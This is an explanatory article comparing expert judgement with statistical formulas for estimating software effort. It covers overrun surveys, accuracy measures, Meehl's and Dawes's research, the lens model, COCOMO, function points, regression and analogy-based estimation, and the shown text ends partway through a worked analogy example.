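# Statistical Prediction Methods versus Expert Judgement in Software Project Estimation

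## What is being estimated, and how do the two approaches differ?

Software effort estimation predicts how much working time a software task or project will take, usually in person-hours or person-months. Clients use these estimates to decide whether a system is worth paying for, suppliers to prepare bids, and project managers to plan and control the work. An organisation can ask people who know that kind of work for an estimate, or it can put facts about the project into a formula, usually one fitted to the records of earlier projects. Researchers have mostly studied the formulas, publishing at least 184 journal papers on them by 2007, according to the review *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007). Most companies ask people anyway. Whether that is a mistake depends on which approach is more accurate, and accuracy is hard to measure.

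### One project, several numbers

The word "estimate" can refer to several different numbers. Before a project starts, its effort could turn out to be anywhere in a lopsided range, because a task that ought to take 100 hours can run over by 150 hours but not under by that much. Jørgensen's *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias* gives an invented example in which the most likely effort is 162 hours. The median, which the project is as likely to exceed as not, is 209 hours, and the mean, the average over many imagined repetitions, is 236. Each is a correct answer to the question of how long the project will take. But a company that ran many such projects and estimated the most likely effort perfectly every time would still use about 46 percent more hours in total than it had estimated.

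A plan, a budget and a bid also differ from an estimate, because each serves some purpose besides realism. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold point out in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* that these purposes conflict. A bid should be low enough to win the contract and high enough to leave a profit. Planned effort should encourage people to work efficiently, while a budget needs a margin so that the project stays within it. One way to keep the figures separate is to base each on a different point in the distribution of possible effort. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe in *Time Predictions* projects that plan on the figure with a 50 percent chance of being enough and budget on the figure with an 85 percent chance.

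In practice, people mix these numbers up. Grimstad and his co-authors logged 32 projects at a Norwegian software company over two years and asked for the most likely effort on each. Most of the answers were something else, typically the most likely effort plus a risk buffer of 10 to 20 percent. The six projects with genuine most-likely estimates overran their estimates by 11 percent on average, while 17 projects with buffered estimates came in 8 percent under. After the researchers removed the buffers, those 17 also showed an overrun of about 10 percent.

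Developers may not know what kind of estimate they have given. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen asked 423 developers in Romania, Ukraine and Poland, just after they had estimated four tasks, what they had meant by their estimates. About 37 percent had meant the effort they would need if they met few or no problems, 27 percent the most likely effort, and only 5 percent the median. Another 22 percent found it hard to say or rejected all the descriptions offered.

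### How large the overruns are

All this makes overrun figures hard to interpret. People usually cite the figure that software projects take 30 to 40 percent more effort than estimated, which comes from Moløkken and Jørgensen's review of ten surveys from 1984 to 2002. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* also found that 60 to 80 percent of projects ran over budget or schedule. Three of the surveys put the typical cost overrun at 33 or 34 percent. The consultancy Standish Group had reported a much more famous 89 percent in 1994, but it refused to tell Moløkken and Jørgensen how it had chosen its sample, and its questionnaire seems to have counted projects that finished ahead of plan as small overruns.

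Newer figures look milder for the typical project and much worse for the unlucky one. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency to underestimate software work when they counted everything, because small tasks dominated the data and people estimated those without bias, or even too high. Among projects of at least 100 hours, the median overrun was about 20 percent. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, gathered estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project came in on its estimate, and underruns were about as common as overruns. Yet the average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, because a minority of projects went wildly over. (The worst was a small workflow customisation with a budget of $1,500, which ended up costing $425,000.)

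These numbers are not evidence of a trend, because Flyvbjerg's team measured money rather than hours, the organisations negotiated the budgets internally, and the data exclude cancelled projects. The typical overrun for the same 4,677 projects is either zero or 80 percent, depending on the choice of average.

### Where the number comes from

Whether an estimate counts as expert judgement or statistical prediction depends only on the last step of the process, which Jørgensen calls the quantification step. This is where an understanding of the work is turned into an amount of effort. In expert judgement, a person takes this step by intuition, while in a statistical method, which the literature also calls a formal model, an explicit rule or formula produces the number.

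Suppose a dental clinic wants to let patients book appointments on its website. An experienced developer reads the request, talks to the clinic, and splits the job into a calendar page, a login, reminder emails and a link to the clinic's existing records. She remembers that a similar link gave trouble last year and estimates 60 hours for it. She estimates 40, 25 and 15 hours for the other parts, which makes 140 in all. Anyone can check how she split the job and added up the hours, but not how she arrived at the 60, because it simply felt right to her. Jørgensen found the same pattern in transcripts of real estimation meetings, where people usually gave few analytical arguments for the hours and often used phrases like "I feel that".

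A colleague uses a formula instead. He counts 30 function points, a measure of software size based on what the software does for its users, such as handling inputs, outputs and stored files. The company's past projects took about 4 hours per function point, so he estimates 120 hours. Anyone using this formula with the same count and records would get the same estimate.

The count of 30 is partly a guess, though, because nobody has designed the booking pages yet. Jørgensen makes this point with a cruder rule, that a small program module of high complexity takes about 30 hours. Somebody still has to judge that the module will be small and highly complex. An optimistic count therefore produces an optimistic estimate, however good the formula. If the colleague dislikes his estimate of 120 and adjusts the count until the result matches his intuition, he is really using expert judgement.

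In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen takes expert judgement to include everything from gut feeling to estimates that draw on historical records, checklists and written guidelines. The developer's estimate of "about 140" hours would be unaided judgement if she had simply given it on the phone, and supported judgement if she had first looked up how long last year's link took and gone through a list of things people tend to forget. Even with that support, she would still have used her own judgement to settle on the final number of hours.

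A group can also support expert judgement. In planning poker, each team member estimates a piece of work individually. If the estimates match, the team keeps that number, and if they differ, the team discusses them until it agrees. The estimates are often in story points, a team's own unitless scale for the relative effort of small pieces of work. According to *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), the procedure benefits from contextual information about the people and resources available but takes a lot of meeting time. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) notes that optimism, a dominant team member or an anchor (a number seen beforehand that pulls the estimate towards itself) can still distort the result.

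Most of the studies in Jørgensen's 2007 review did not describe how their experts had worked, so a hurried guess and a careful, well-documented estimate can both be classed as expert judgement.

### Which approach companies use

Expert judgement is much more common than formal models in every survey that reports how often each is used. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, 83 percent of estimators relied mainly on informal comparison with earlier projects and 7 percent on models. Among Dutch organisations that made estimates, 62 percent used intuition and experience and 16 percent used formal models. In New Zealand, 86 percent of organisations used expert judgement and 26 percent used formal models, with some using both. Jørgensen, who collected these figures, found no study in which formal models had produced most of the estimates.

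The percentages date from the 1990s, so they can't be taken as current. More recent work points the same way but gives no percentages. *How to Measure Performance in Agile Software Development?* (2024) reports frequent use of expert estimation at the company it covers, especially for planning releases. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* lists planning poker, expert judgement and use case points (a counting method, and so closer to a formula) as the most popular techniques among teams that work in story points. It also surveyed ten experienced developers and chose planning poker on their advice. That is a small sample, but nothing in either paper suggests that formulas have become the main method.

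### How accuracy is scored

The most common accuracy measure in this field is the percentage error, which is the gap between actual and estimated effort divided by the actual effort. The average over many projects is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which software researchers often call the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE).

If a task took 100 hours, an estimate of 50 hours has a percentage error of 50 percent and an estimate of 200 has an error of 100 percent, although both are off by a factor of two. The error of an underestimate cannot exceed 100 percent, which is the error of a zero-hour estimate, but the error of an overestimate has no limit. Log error, the logarithm of the ratio of estimated to actual effort, removes this imbalance. Using natural logarithms, it is −0.69 for the estimate of 50 and +0.69 for the estimate of 200.

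The imbalance gives anyone whose score is MAPE a reason to aim low. Say a task is equally likely to take 100 hours or 200:

| Estimate | Error if it takes 100 hours | Error if it takes 200 hours | Average percentage error | Average size of log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 150 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.35 |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.35 |

The lowest estimate wins on MAPE, while log error has no preference among the three.

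Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022) show in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)* that if effort follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided shape they think reasonable for much software work, the estimate with the lowest expected MAPE is the most likely effort, not the median or the mean. For the invented project with the three averages, that estimate is 162 hours, although the project has an even chance of needing more than 209.

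An earlier paper, *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002), had already concluded that the measure fails to pick out the best model, and that 15 to 25 years of published comparisons were therefore unreliable. That is probably too sweeping for comparisons in which every estimate was meant to be the most likely effort. The problem arises when the estimates are of different quantities. A formula fitted by ordinary regression estimates the mean, or something near the median if its builder worked with logarithms, while many developers give the most likely effort or a more optimistic figure. MAPE can then make the developers look more accurate merely because they estimated a different quantity.

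The actual hours also need careful interpretation. One project in the Norwegian company had an overrun of 50 percent, which fell to 10 percent once Grimstad's team allowed for functionality added after the estimate. Cutting work can have the opposite effect. A member of Grimstad's team worked on a project that met its deadline and budget because the project team cut back on testing, so an estimate that was too low was recorded as accurate.

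A score also means little without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose a team's next five tasks take 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 hours. Someone who estimates 100 hours for every task, because that is the team's past average, will have a MAPE of about 12 percent without considering the tasks at all. A method with an average error of 15 percent on these tasks would be less accurate than that. Any method, whether a formula or a person, should at least beat a simple baseline like this one.

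With enough adjustable terms, a formula can match ten past projects almost perfectly and still fail badly on the eleventh. Careful evaluators therefore fit the formula on some projects and score it on others, and Hewamalage (2022) includes this split among the basic steps of forecast evaluation. When projects are scarce, researchers can hold back one at a time. Niessink and van Vliet did this in 1997 with 140 changes to an industrial software system, predicting each change from the other 139. Jørgensen observes that the comparison was still not quite even. The formulas could use data from later changes, whereas the experts had only the earlier ones when they made their estimates. The experts had an advantage too, because their estimates could influence how long people then spent on a change, whereas the formulas' predictions were made afterwards.

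## Why did forecasting research expect formulas to beat experts?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on predicting what a patient, student or prisoner will do. Meehl used "clinical" prediction to mean expert judgement and "statistical" prediction to mean putting the known facts into a formula or a table. He found about twenty studies that had tried both. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the statistical method did at least as well in every one. Meehl had at first credited one study to the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Later researchers repeated the comparison more than a hundred times with much the same result, so anyone who knew this literature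 had good reason to expect formulas to beat experts in software as well.

### From parole boards to 136 studies

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his offence, age and previous record, and counted how many were in his favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

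Prison psychiatrists had also judged the parolees. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but far worse at predicting failure. In Recht's figures, the count did about as well as the better of two psychiatrists at both. The count produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

In a 1943 study, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with those of a formula. The formula used each student's school grades and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

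A formula can outperform experts even when some of its inputs are subjective. In 1941 Wittman tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. The scale added up 30 ratings, which ranged from facts, such as how long the illness had lasted, to speculation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgement, based on earlier research. The scale made correct predictions for roughly 81 percent of the 343 patients, compared with about 45 percent for the psychiatric staff. This result is encouraging for software estimation, where the size count that goes into a formula is often partly a guess.

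Grove later gathered every study he could find that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour, 136 in all, with 617 comparisons. He converted the accuracy scores to a common scale and took the median difference within each study as its result. He counted a study as a win for formulas or experts if that difference was at least 0.1, which is the difference between being right 50 percent of the time and 60 percent. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and the other 64 had smaller differences. The full report, which Grove and colleagues published in 2000, has nearly the same split. Recht adds that large margins were more common among the formulas' wins than among the experts' wins.

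Formulas and experts tied in almost half of the studies. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper. That makes sense when the data are already on file, but less so when someone first has to count function points.

Grove and Meehl also looked for something the eight exceptions had in common, such as a field or a type of expert, and found nothing. The experts' experience made little or no difference either. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and in no study did the formula have all of the experts' information and more. They therefore attributed the experts' eight wins to chance and to this extra information. A defender of expert judgement could answer that the ability to use extra information is the reason to consult experts.

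A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions. By Recht's account, the formula did better in 52 percent of them, the clinician did better in 10 percent, and the two did about equally well in 38 percent.

### How crude the formula can be

Most of the formulas in these studies multiply each cue (a piece of information about the case) by a weight and add up the results. Regression picks the weights that fit past cases best. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked how much the choice of weights matters. He and his colleague Corrigan had built 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction problems by drawing the weights at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also put all the cues on a common scale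 and gave each one the same weight.

The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly:

| Prediction | Experts | Formula imitating the experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
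| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the experts in all four rows, though only narrowly in the first. (In a fifth problem, a laboratory task with ellipses, random weights tied with the experts.) Equal weights did better still, and beat regression in three rows. The 0.19 in the last row is less reliable than the other figures because it comes from only 23 students.

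The column for formulas that imitate the experts perhaps has the most surprising results. A researcher builds such a formula by fitting a regression to an expert's own judgements instead of to the outcomes. Although the formula uses no data on what happened to the students or patients, it predicts those outcomes more accurately than the expert does.

Dawes knew of one published study in which experts beat the formulas imitating them. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, compared with 72 percent for the formulas. Goldberg then rescaled some heavily skewed financial ratios, reanalysed the data, and found that 72 percent of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were correct for 80 percent of the firms,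 and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

Random weights can work this well because different weightings of the same cues mostly produce similar rankings. Even if two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first one double has a correlation of 0.80 with a formula that counts the second one double. As long as each cue pushes the prediction in the right direction, the exact weights make only a modest difference. The choice of cues matters much more. Dawes thought that experts were good at choosing cues but went wrong when they combined them in their heads.

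The clearest illustration is a 1972 study by Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. But a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

Dawes also warned that regression needs roughly 15 to 20 past cases per cue before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights. By that rule, a software company with records of 40 projects should fit weights for about two cues. Grove and Meehl, however, found that fitted weights generally did better than simple sums. The two findings may not conflict, since Grove and Meehl were describing sums of raw scores, and Dawes thought it made no sense to add up cues before putting them on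 a common scale.

### Two reasons, and how much each one costs

In his review, Jørgensen summarises two reasons Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave in 1989 for why formulas do better than experts. A formula always gives the same answer to the same input, while an expert's answer may vary from day to day. A formula also weights each cue by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past, while experts struggle to tell useful cues from useless ones, partly because they get poor feedback. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them carelessly, gets a small tip and concludes that he was right.

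Researchers can measure how much each of these problems reduces accuracy with the lens model, a way of analysing judgement that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Suppose a developer estimates a long series of tasks, and somebody records the same few cues for each one, such as the number of screens, the number of outside systems to connect and whether the team knows the technology. After the work is done, a researcher runs two regressions on those cues, one to predict the actual hours and one to predict the developer's estimates. Each regression produces a weighted sum of the cues and leaves a remainder that the cues do not explain.

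Five correlations describe the situation:

- r is the correlation between her estimates and the actual hours, which is the measure of her accuracy.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the actual hours and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It shows how predictable the work is from these cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between her estimates and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It shows how consistently she follows her own weighting.
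- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it is 1 if her weighting amounts to the same thing as the best one.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is above 0 if, when she departs from her usual weighting, she tends to do so in the right direction.

Regression leaves a remainder that has no correlation with any of the cues, so neither remainder can correlate with either weighted sum. That leaves only two ways for her estimates to track the actual hours: through the weighted sums or through the remainders. If both the estimates and the actual hours are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Multiplying each pair by the correlation between its members, and adding the two results, gives the lens model equation:

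r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

If G is 0.95, Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is 0, the developer's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.53. A formula that copies her weighting can beat her because it applies that weighting the same way every time, which raises Rₛ to 1 and accuracy to 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.67. A formula with the best possible weights would reach 0.70. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.17 gap between her and the best formula, and imperfect weighting accounts for less than 0.04.

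Now suppose she also knows which colleague will do each task, which the cues don't include. She estimates above her usual figure for the slower colleagues, and their tasks do tend to take longer. If this raises C to 0.3, the second half of the equation becomes 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.6, or 0.13, and her accuracy rises to 0.66. This makes up for almost everything she lost through inconsistency, though "inconsistency" is no longer quite the right word, because some of her departures from her usual weighting reflect real knowledge. She would need a C of about 0.39 to match the best formula.

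Values that high are unusual. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. On average, G was 0.81, Rₑ was 0.79, Rₛ was 0.80 and C was 0.05. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and formulas that imitated them would have scored 0.64. The 0.64 is probably a little too high, since nobody tested the formulas on new cases.

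Differences between judges and between tasks matter more for software than the averages do. C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts used information missing from the researchers' equations. However, the experts matched the best weighting less closely than the novices did, and overall they were no more accurate. In tasks with more than three cues, accuracy averaged 0.46 when the experimenter gave judges the cue values and 0.62 when judges had to work out the values, and often find the cues, themselves. A developer who reads a request and talks to the client also has to find and interpret the cues. Laboratory tasks that give people a row of numbers may therefore make experts look worse than they are.

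These scores are all correlations, which limits their use to a software company. A developer whose estimates are always half of the actual hours has a perfect correlation of 1. Dawes defended the measure by arguing that most important decisions are choices between candidates, so only the ranking matters. That is true of university admissions, but a client who wants to know whether a system will take 200 hours or 400 needs the number itself. The lens model equation also doesn't account for constant over-optimism.

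### Whether the scoring decides the winner

Recht offers a simpler explanation for the formulas' record. He argues that judging forecasts by their average score favours formulas almost by definition. A forecaster who has only the recorded facts has no basis for treating cases differently when those facts are identical. The best policy is to give all such cases the answer that scores best on average, and past records show which answer that is, provided that the future resembles the past.

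Suppose 70 out of every 100 tasks with the same description take more than a week. A rule that always predicts "more than a week" will be right about 70 times in 100. A developer given the same description might feel that some of the tasks must be short, and predict "more than a week" for only 70 of them. If she can't tell which tasks are short, she will be right about 58 times.

This reasoning is correct, but it cannot explain all of the evidence. It shows only that the best rule must win, and Burgess's count and Dawes's random weights were both far from the best rule. It also assumes that both sides have the same facts, whereas most of Grove's experts had more. I would therefore attribute the experts' poor results against crude rules to the experts themselves rather than to the scoring.

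In Recht's account, Meehl's original question covered only problems with a short list of possible answers and a fixed set of information, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Software estimation includes both kinds of work. Realising that a booking website will need a link to the clinic's old records is open-ended, and a formula that uses the number of links can't account for this one until somebody has thought of it. Estimating how many hours the link will take is much closer to the problems Meehl studied.

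### The professor's broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should beat the formula. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. Researchers now call a specific fact like this, which the formula does not include, a "broken-leg cue".

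Meehl accepted that people can spot such things, but he insisted on judging their exceptions by the overall record. Suppose the table is right on 90 Fridays out of 100, and a neighbour follows it unless she sees a reason not to. On two Fridays when the table would be wrong, she notices an injury and correctly predicts that Glotz will stay at home. On four others she hears him coughing and predicts that he will stay in, but he goes anyway. She is right on 88 Fridays, two fewer than the table, even though she had more information.

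Grove's results suggest that something like this happens often, because the experts usually had extra information but rarely beat the formulas. Still, much of that information was like what Sarbin's counsellors had, such as a student's hobbies and the magazines in the home, and few of those facts can have been as decisive as a broken leg.

Software estimators may have better information than a formula uses. Jørgensen gives the example of knowing that the developer assigned to a task has already solved a very similar one. Estimators also read the requirements and hear the client explain them, and putting all of that into a formula is hardly practical.

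The classic evidence is hard to apply to software. Dawes, Faust and Meehl held that a fair comparison requires both sides to use the same information, but Jørgensen points out that this condition usually fails in software companies. A researcher could meet it only by withholding information that estimators normally have. Such an experiment would show whether experts or formulas are better at combining the same facts, but a company choosing how to estimate needs to know which is more accurate when each uses all the information it would normally have, and the answer may be different.

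### Forecasts with context

Jørgensen looked for studies closer to those working conditions and found them mainly in forecasting research. Webby and O'Connor (1996) and Goodwin (2000) found that judgement beat statistical models when experts had a lot of contextual information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacked. In the lens model, C can be high in these situations.

Sanders and Ritzman found in 1991 that judgement did better than models in unstable conditions and worse in stable ones. This fits Recht's argument, which holds only if the future resembles the past. A formula fitted to last year's projects still reflects last year's relationships after a team switches to new tools, while a person can at least notice the switch.

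Lawrence and O'Connor concluded more broadly in 1996 that many of the studies in which models beat experts took place in settings that suited models. The important variables were well known and specified in advance, successive values did not depend on one another, and the expert had little private information. Real forecasting often does not meet these conditions.

These results are a reason to doubt that formulas will beat experts everywhere, but they don't show that more information always helps. Whitecotton, Sanders and colleagues found in 1998 that irrelevant information could make judgement less accurate than the model. A developer who spends an afternoon with the client learns both useful and irrelevant things, and has to tell them apart before she gives her estimate.

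## How does a statistical method turn project data into an estimate?

A statistical method applies a formula to facts about the project that somebody has already chosen by studying past projects. Some formulas multiply the numbers for these facts together, while others average the hours taken by past projects with similar facts.

Jørgensen gives the general form of the multiplying kind:

Effort = a × size^b × adjustment factor

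Size is the amount of software, in lines of code or function points. The constant a sets the overall level of effort, so it is higher for a slow organisation than for a fast one. The exponent b controls how effort grows with size. Twice the software takes twice the effort if b is 1, and about 2.3 times the effort if b is 1.2. The adjustment factor raises or lowers the estimate to account for things like difficult requirements, skilled staff and good tools.

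In most published versions, b is slightly above 1. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives two main reasons: larger projects have more people, who spend more time communicating, and every new part has to work with all the others. Fixed start-up work has the opposite effect and can push b below 1 for small projects.

### COCOMO

The best-known formula of this form is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Sullivan and Darabond (1986), in *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing of DOD software*, trace it to 63 projects that the company TRW completed between 1964 and 1979. Boehm set the formula's numbers using both curve fitting and the judgement of project managers.

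The simplest version, Basic COCOMO, needs only the number of lines, in thousands, and the type of project. "Organic" projects are fairly small, in a stable and familiar setting. "Embedded" projects have to fit into a larger system under tight constraints, and "semidetached" projects fall in between. For 32,000 lines of code, the three formulas give:

| Project type | Formula | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
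| Organic | 2.4 × size^1.05 | 91 |
| Semidetached | 3.0 × size^1.12 | 146 |
| Embedded | 3.6 × size^1.20 | 230 |

In the organic case, 32 to the power 1.05 is about 38, and 2.4 times 38 is about 91 person-months. A COCOMO person-month is 152 working hours, so the estimate is roughly 13,900 hours.

Somebody has to choose the project type and guess the number of lines before anyone has written them. Sullivan and Darabond mention past size estimates that were wrong by up to a factor of three. If the 32,000 lines turned out to be 96,000, the organic formula would give 290 person-months instead of 91.

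Intermediate COCOMO adds 15 ratings, which Boehm called cost drivers, for things like the capability of the programmers. Each rating corresponds to a multiplier, which is 1 for an ordinary project. The organic formula becomes 3.2 × size^1.05 times all 15 multipliers, so 32,000 lines take 122 person-months if every rating is ordinary. Very capable programmers have a multiplier of 0.70, which reduces this to 85, and very weak ones have a multiplier of 1.42, which raises it to 173. (The constant is 3.2 rather than 2.4 presumably because the typical organic project in Boehm's data had better than ordinary ratings, and the Basic version has to build that advantage into its constant.)

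COCOMO II, which Boehm and his colleagues fitted to 161 projects, has 17 such ratings. It also replaces the three project types with five "scale factors", which describe how familiar the product is, how flexible the requirements are, how far the team has resolved the main design risks, how well the people involved cooperate, and how mature the organisation's working methods are. The exponent is 0.91 plus the sum of the five scores divided by 100. Average scores sum to 18.97, which gives an exponent of 1.10, so the estimate for 32,000 lines is 2.94 × 32^1.10, or 133 person-months.

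The table shows what happens to those 133 person-months when some of the ratings change:

| Change from an average project | Multiplier | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 133 |
| A failure would cause a high financial loss | 1.10 | 146 |
| Very high complexity | 1.34 | 178 |
| Analysts and programmers both in the 90th percentile | 0.54 | 72 |
| Analysts and programmers both in the 15th percentile | 1.90 | 253 |

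The scale factors matter more as projects grow. For a product of 100,000 lines with otherwise average ratings, the estimate is 194 person-months with the best score on all five factors and 832 with the worst.

Much of this precision depends on personal assessments. Analysts at the 75th percentile get a multiplier of 0.85 and those at the 90th get 0.71, a difference of 19 person-months on the project above. Few managers could say with confidence which percentile describes their analysts. For complexity and two of the scale factors, the USC Center for Software Engineering tells the estimator to take a "subjective weighted average" over a list of characteristics.

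### Counting functions instead of lines

Nobody knows at the start of a project how many lines of code it will need, but a written description of the system may already show what it has to do. Allan Albrecht of IBM therefore proposed function points in 1979. According to InformIT's *Function Points*, he considered them far more practical than lines of code, and an international users' group took over the counting rules in 1986.

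The person counting lists five kinds of things: inputs, outputs, inquiries (questions that the system answers immediately), files that the system maintains, and files that it shares with other systems. Each item is of low, average or high complexity, depending on how many data fields and files it involves. Each combination of kind and complexity has a fixed number of points. A count for the dental clinic's booking website might look like this:

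| What the website does | Kind | Complexity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a file of appointments | Internal file | Low | 7 |
| Uses the clinic's patient records | Shared file | Low | 5 |
| Lets patients book | Input | Average | 4 |
| Lets patients cancel | Input | Low | 3 |
| Shows free times | Inquiry | Low | 3 |
| Checks a patient's login | Inquiry | Low | 3 |
| Sends reminder emails | Output | Average | 5 |
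| Total | | | 30 |

Booking is of average complexity because it involves two files and, say, eight data fields.

In the traditional method, the estimator then rates each of 14 characteristics of the whole system, such as its performance requirements, from 0 to 0.05. Adding 0.65 to the sum of these ratings gives a multiplier between 0.65 and 1.35, so the 30 points could become anywhere from about 20 to 40. COCOMO II replaces this step with its own ratings because its developers found that a single characteristic, such as the reuse of old code, can change effort by more than 5 percent.

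Estimators commonly convert points to effort in one of two ways. The company in the example multiplies the points by its past average of 4 hours per point, which gives 120 hours. An estimator without such an average can convert the points into lines of code, using published ratios such as 53 lines per point for Java and 128 for C, and then enter the line count into COCOMO.

If the clinic later asks for a way to move appointments (3 points) and a daily list for the dentists (4 points), the count rises to 37 and the estimate to 148 hours.

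### Regression on logarithms

An average like 4 hours per point assumes that effort rises in proportion to size. Regression can check this. Matson and Huguenard (2007), in *Evaluating Aptness of a Regression Model*, used 104 projects that AT&T completed between 1986 and 1991. They first fitted a straight line:

Hours = 586 + 15.1 × function points

The line missed large projects by many more hours than small ones. This is a problem because ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a few huge projects can largely determine where the line goes. The difference also means no single margin of error in hours is right for both small and large projects.

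Logarithms help because they turn ratios into differences. The gap between 100 hours and 200 is the same on a logarithmic scale as the gap between 10,000 and 20,000, so a project that takes twice as long as expected counts equally whatever its size. Taking logarithms also turns the general form, without its adjustment factor, into a straight line:

ln(effort) = ln(a) + b × ln(size)

Ordinary regression can therefore estimate both a and b. For the AT&T projects, Matson and Huguenard got 2.514 for ln(a) and 1.002 for b. The estimated effort is then about 12.4 hours times the number of function points to the power 1.002, so effort was almost exactly proportional to size. But the 95 percent confidence interval for b runs from 0.82 to 1.19, so the data are also compatible with the exponent of 1.05 or 1.12 in Basic COCOMO.

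For a system of 381 function points, the logarithmic formula gives 4,777 hours and the straight line gives about 6,350. Most of this gap arises because the straight line estimates the mean effort, while the logarithmic formula roughly estimates the median. If effort is log-normal, the mean equals the median times e^(s²/2), where s² is the variance of the errors on the logarithmic scale. Here s² is 0.67, so the mean is about 1.39 times 4,777, or 6,660 hours, which is close to the straight line's estimate.

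Size alone leaves much of the variation in effort unexplained. For the smallest project, with 119 function points, the formula gives about 1,490 hours, and the actual effort should fall between 379 and 5,847 hours 90 percent of the time. Matson and Huguenard doubt that such a wide range is very useful in practice. They advise basing the main estimate on a detailed analysis of the work and using the formula as a check and a measure of uncertainty. Adding the operating system, database and programming language to the formula raised the share of variation it explained from 53 percent to about 70 percent.

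### Averaging similar projects

Analogy-based estimation uses the known effort of similar finished projects instead of an equation linking size to effort. The developer who remembered last year's link to another system was already reasoning by analogy, but she chose the comparison and estimated the hours by intuition. In 1997, Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield published a formal version in which a computer does both. Shepperd describes each finished project as a point in a space with one dimension for each recorded feature, with the points closest to the new project serving as "donors" of their known effort.

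Suppose the company has records of five past projects. The clinic's website has 30 function points and one link to an outside system, and it uses technology the team already knows.

| Past project | Function points | Outside links | Technology | Hours | Distance from the clinic's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym class booking | 35 | 1 | Familiar | 145 | 0.13 |
| Library room booking | 25 | 0 | Familiar | 105 | 0.36 |
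| Online shop | 60 | 3 | Familiar | 210 | 1.00 |
| Newsletter tool | 20 | 0 | New | 85 | 1.08 |
| Stock system | 50 | 2 | New | 220 | 1.17 |

The program puts the features on a common scale before measuring distances. Otherwise a difference of 10 function points would count ten times as much as the difference between familiar and new technology. Function points in the table range from 20 to 60, so a difference of 5 becomes 5/40, or 0.125. Links range from 0 to 3, so a difference of one link becomes 0.33. The difference in technology is 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the library project this is √(0.125² + 0.33² + 0²), or 0.36.

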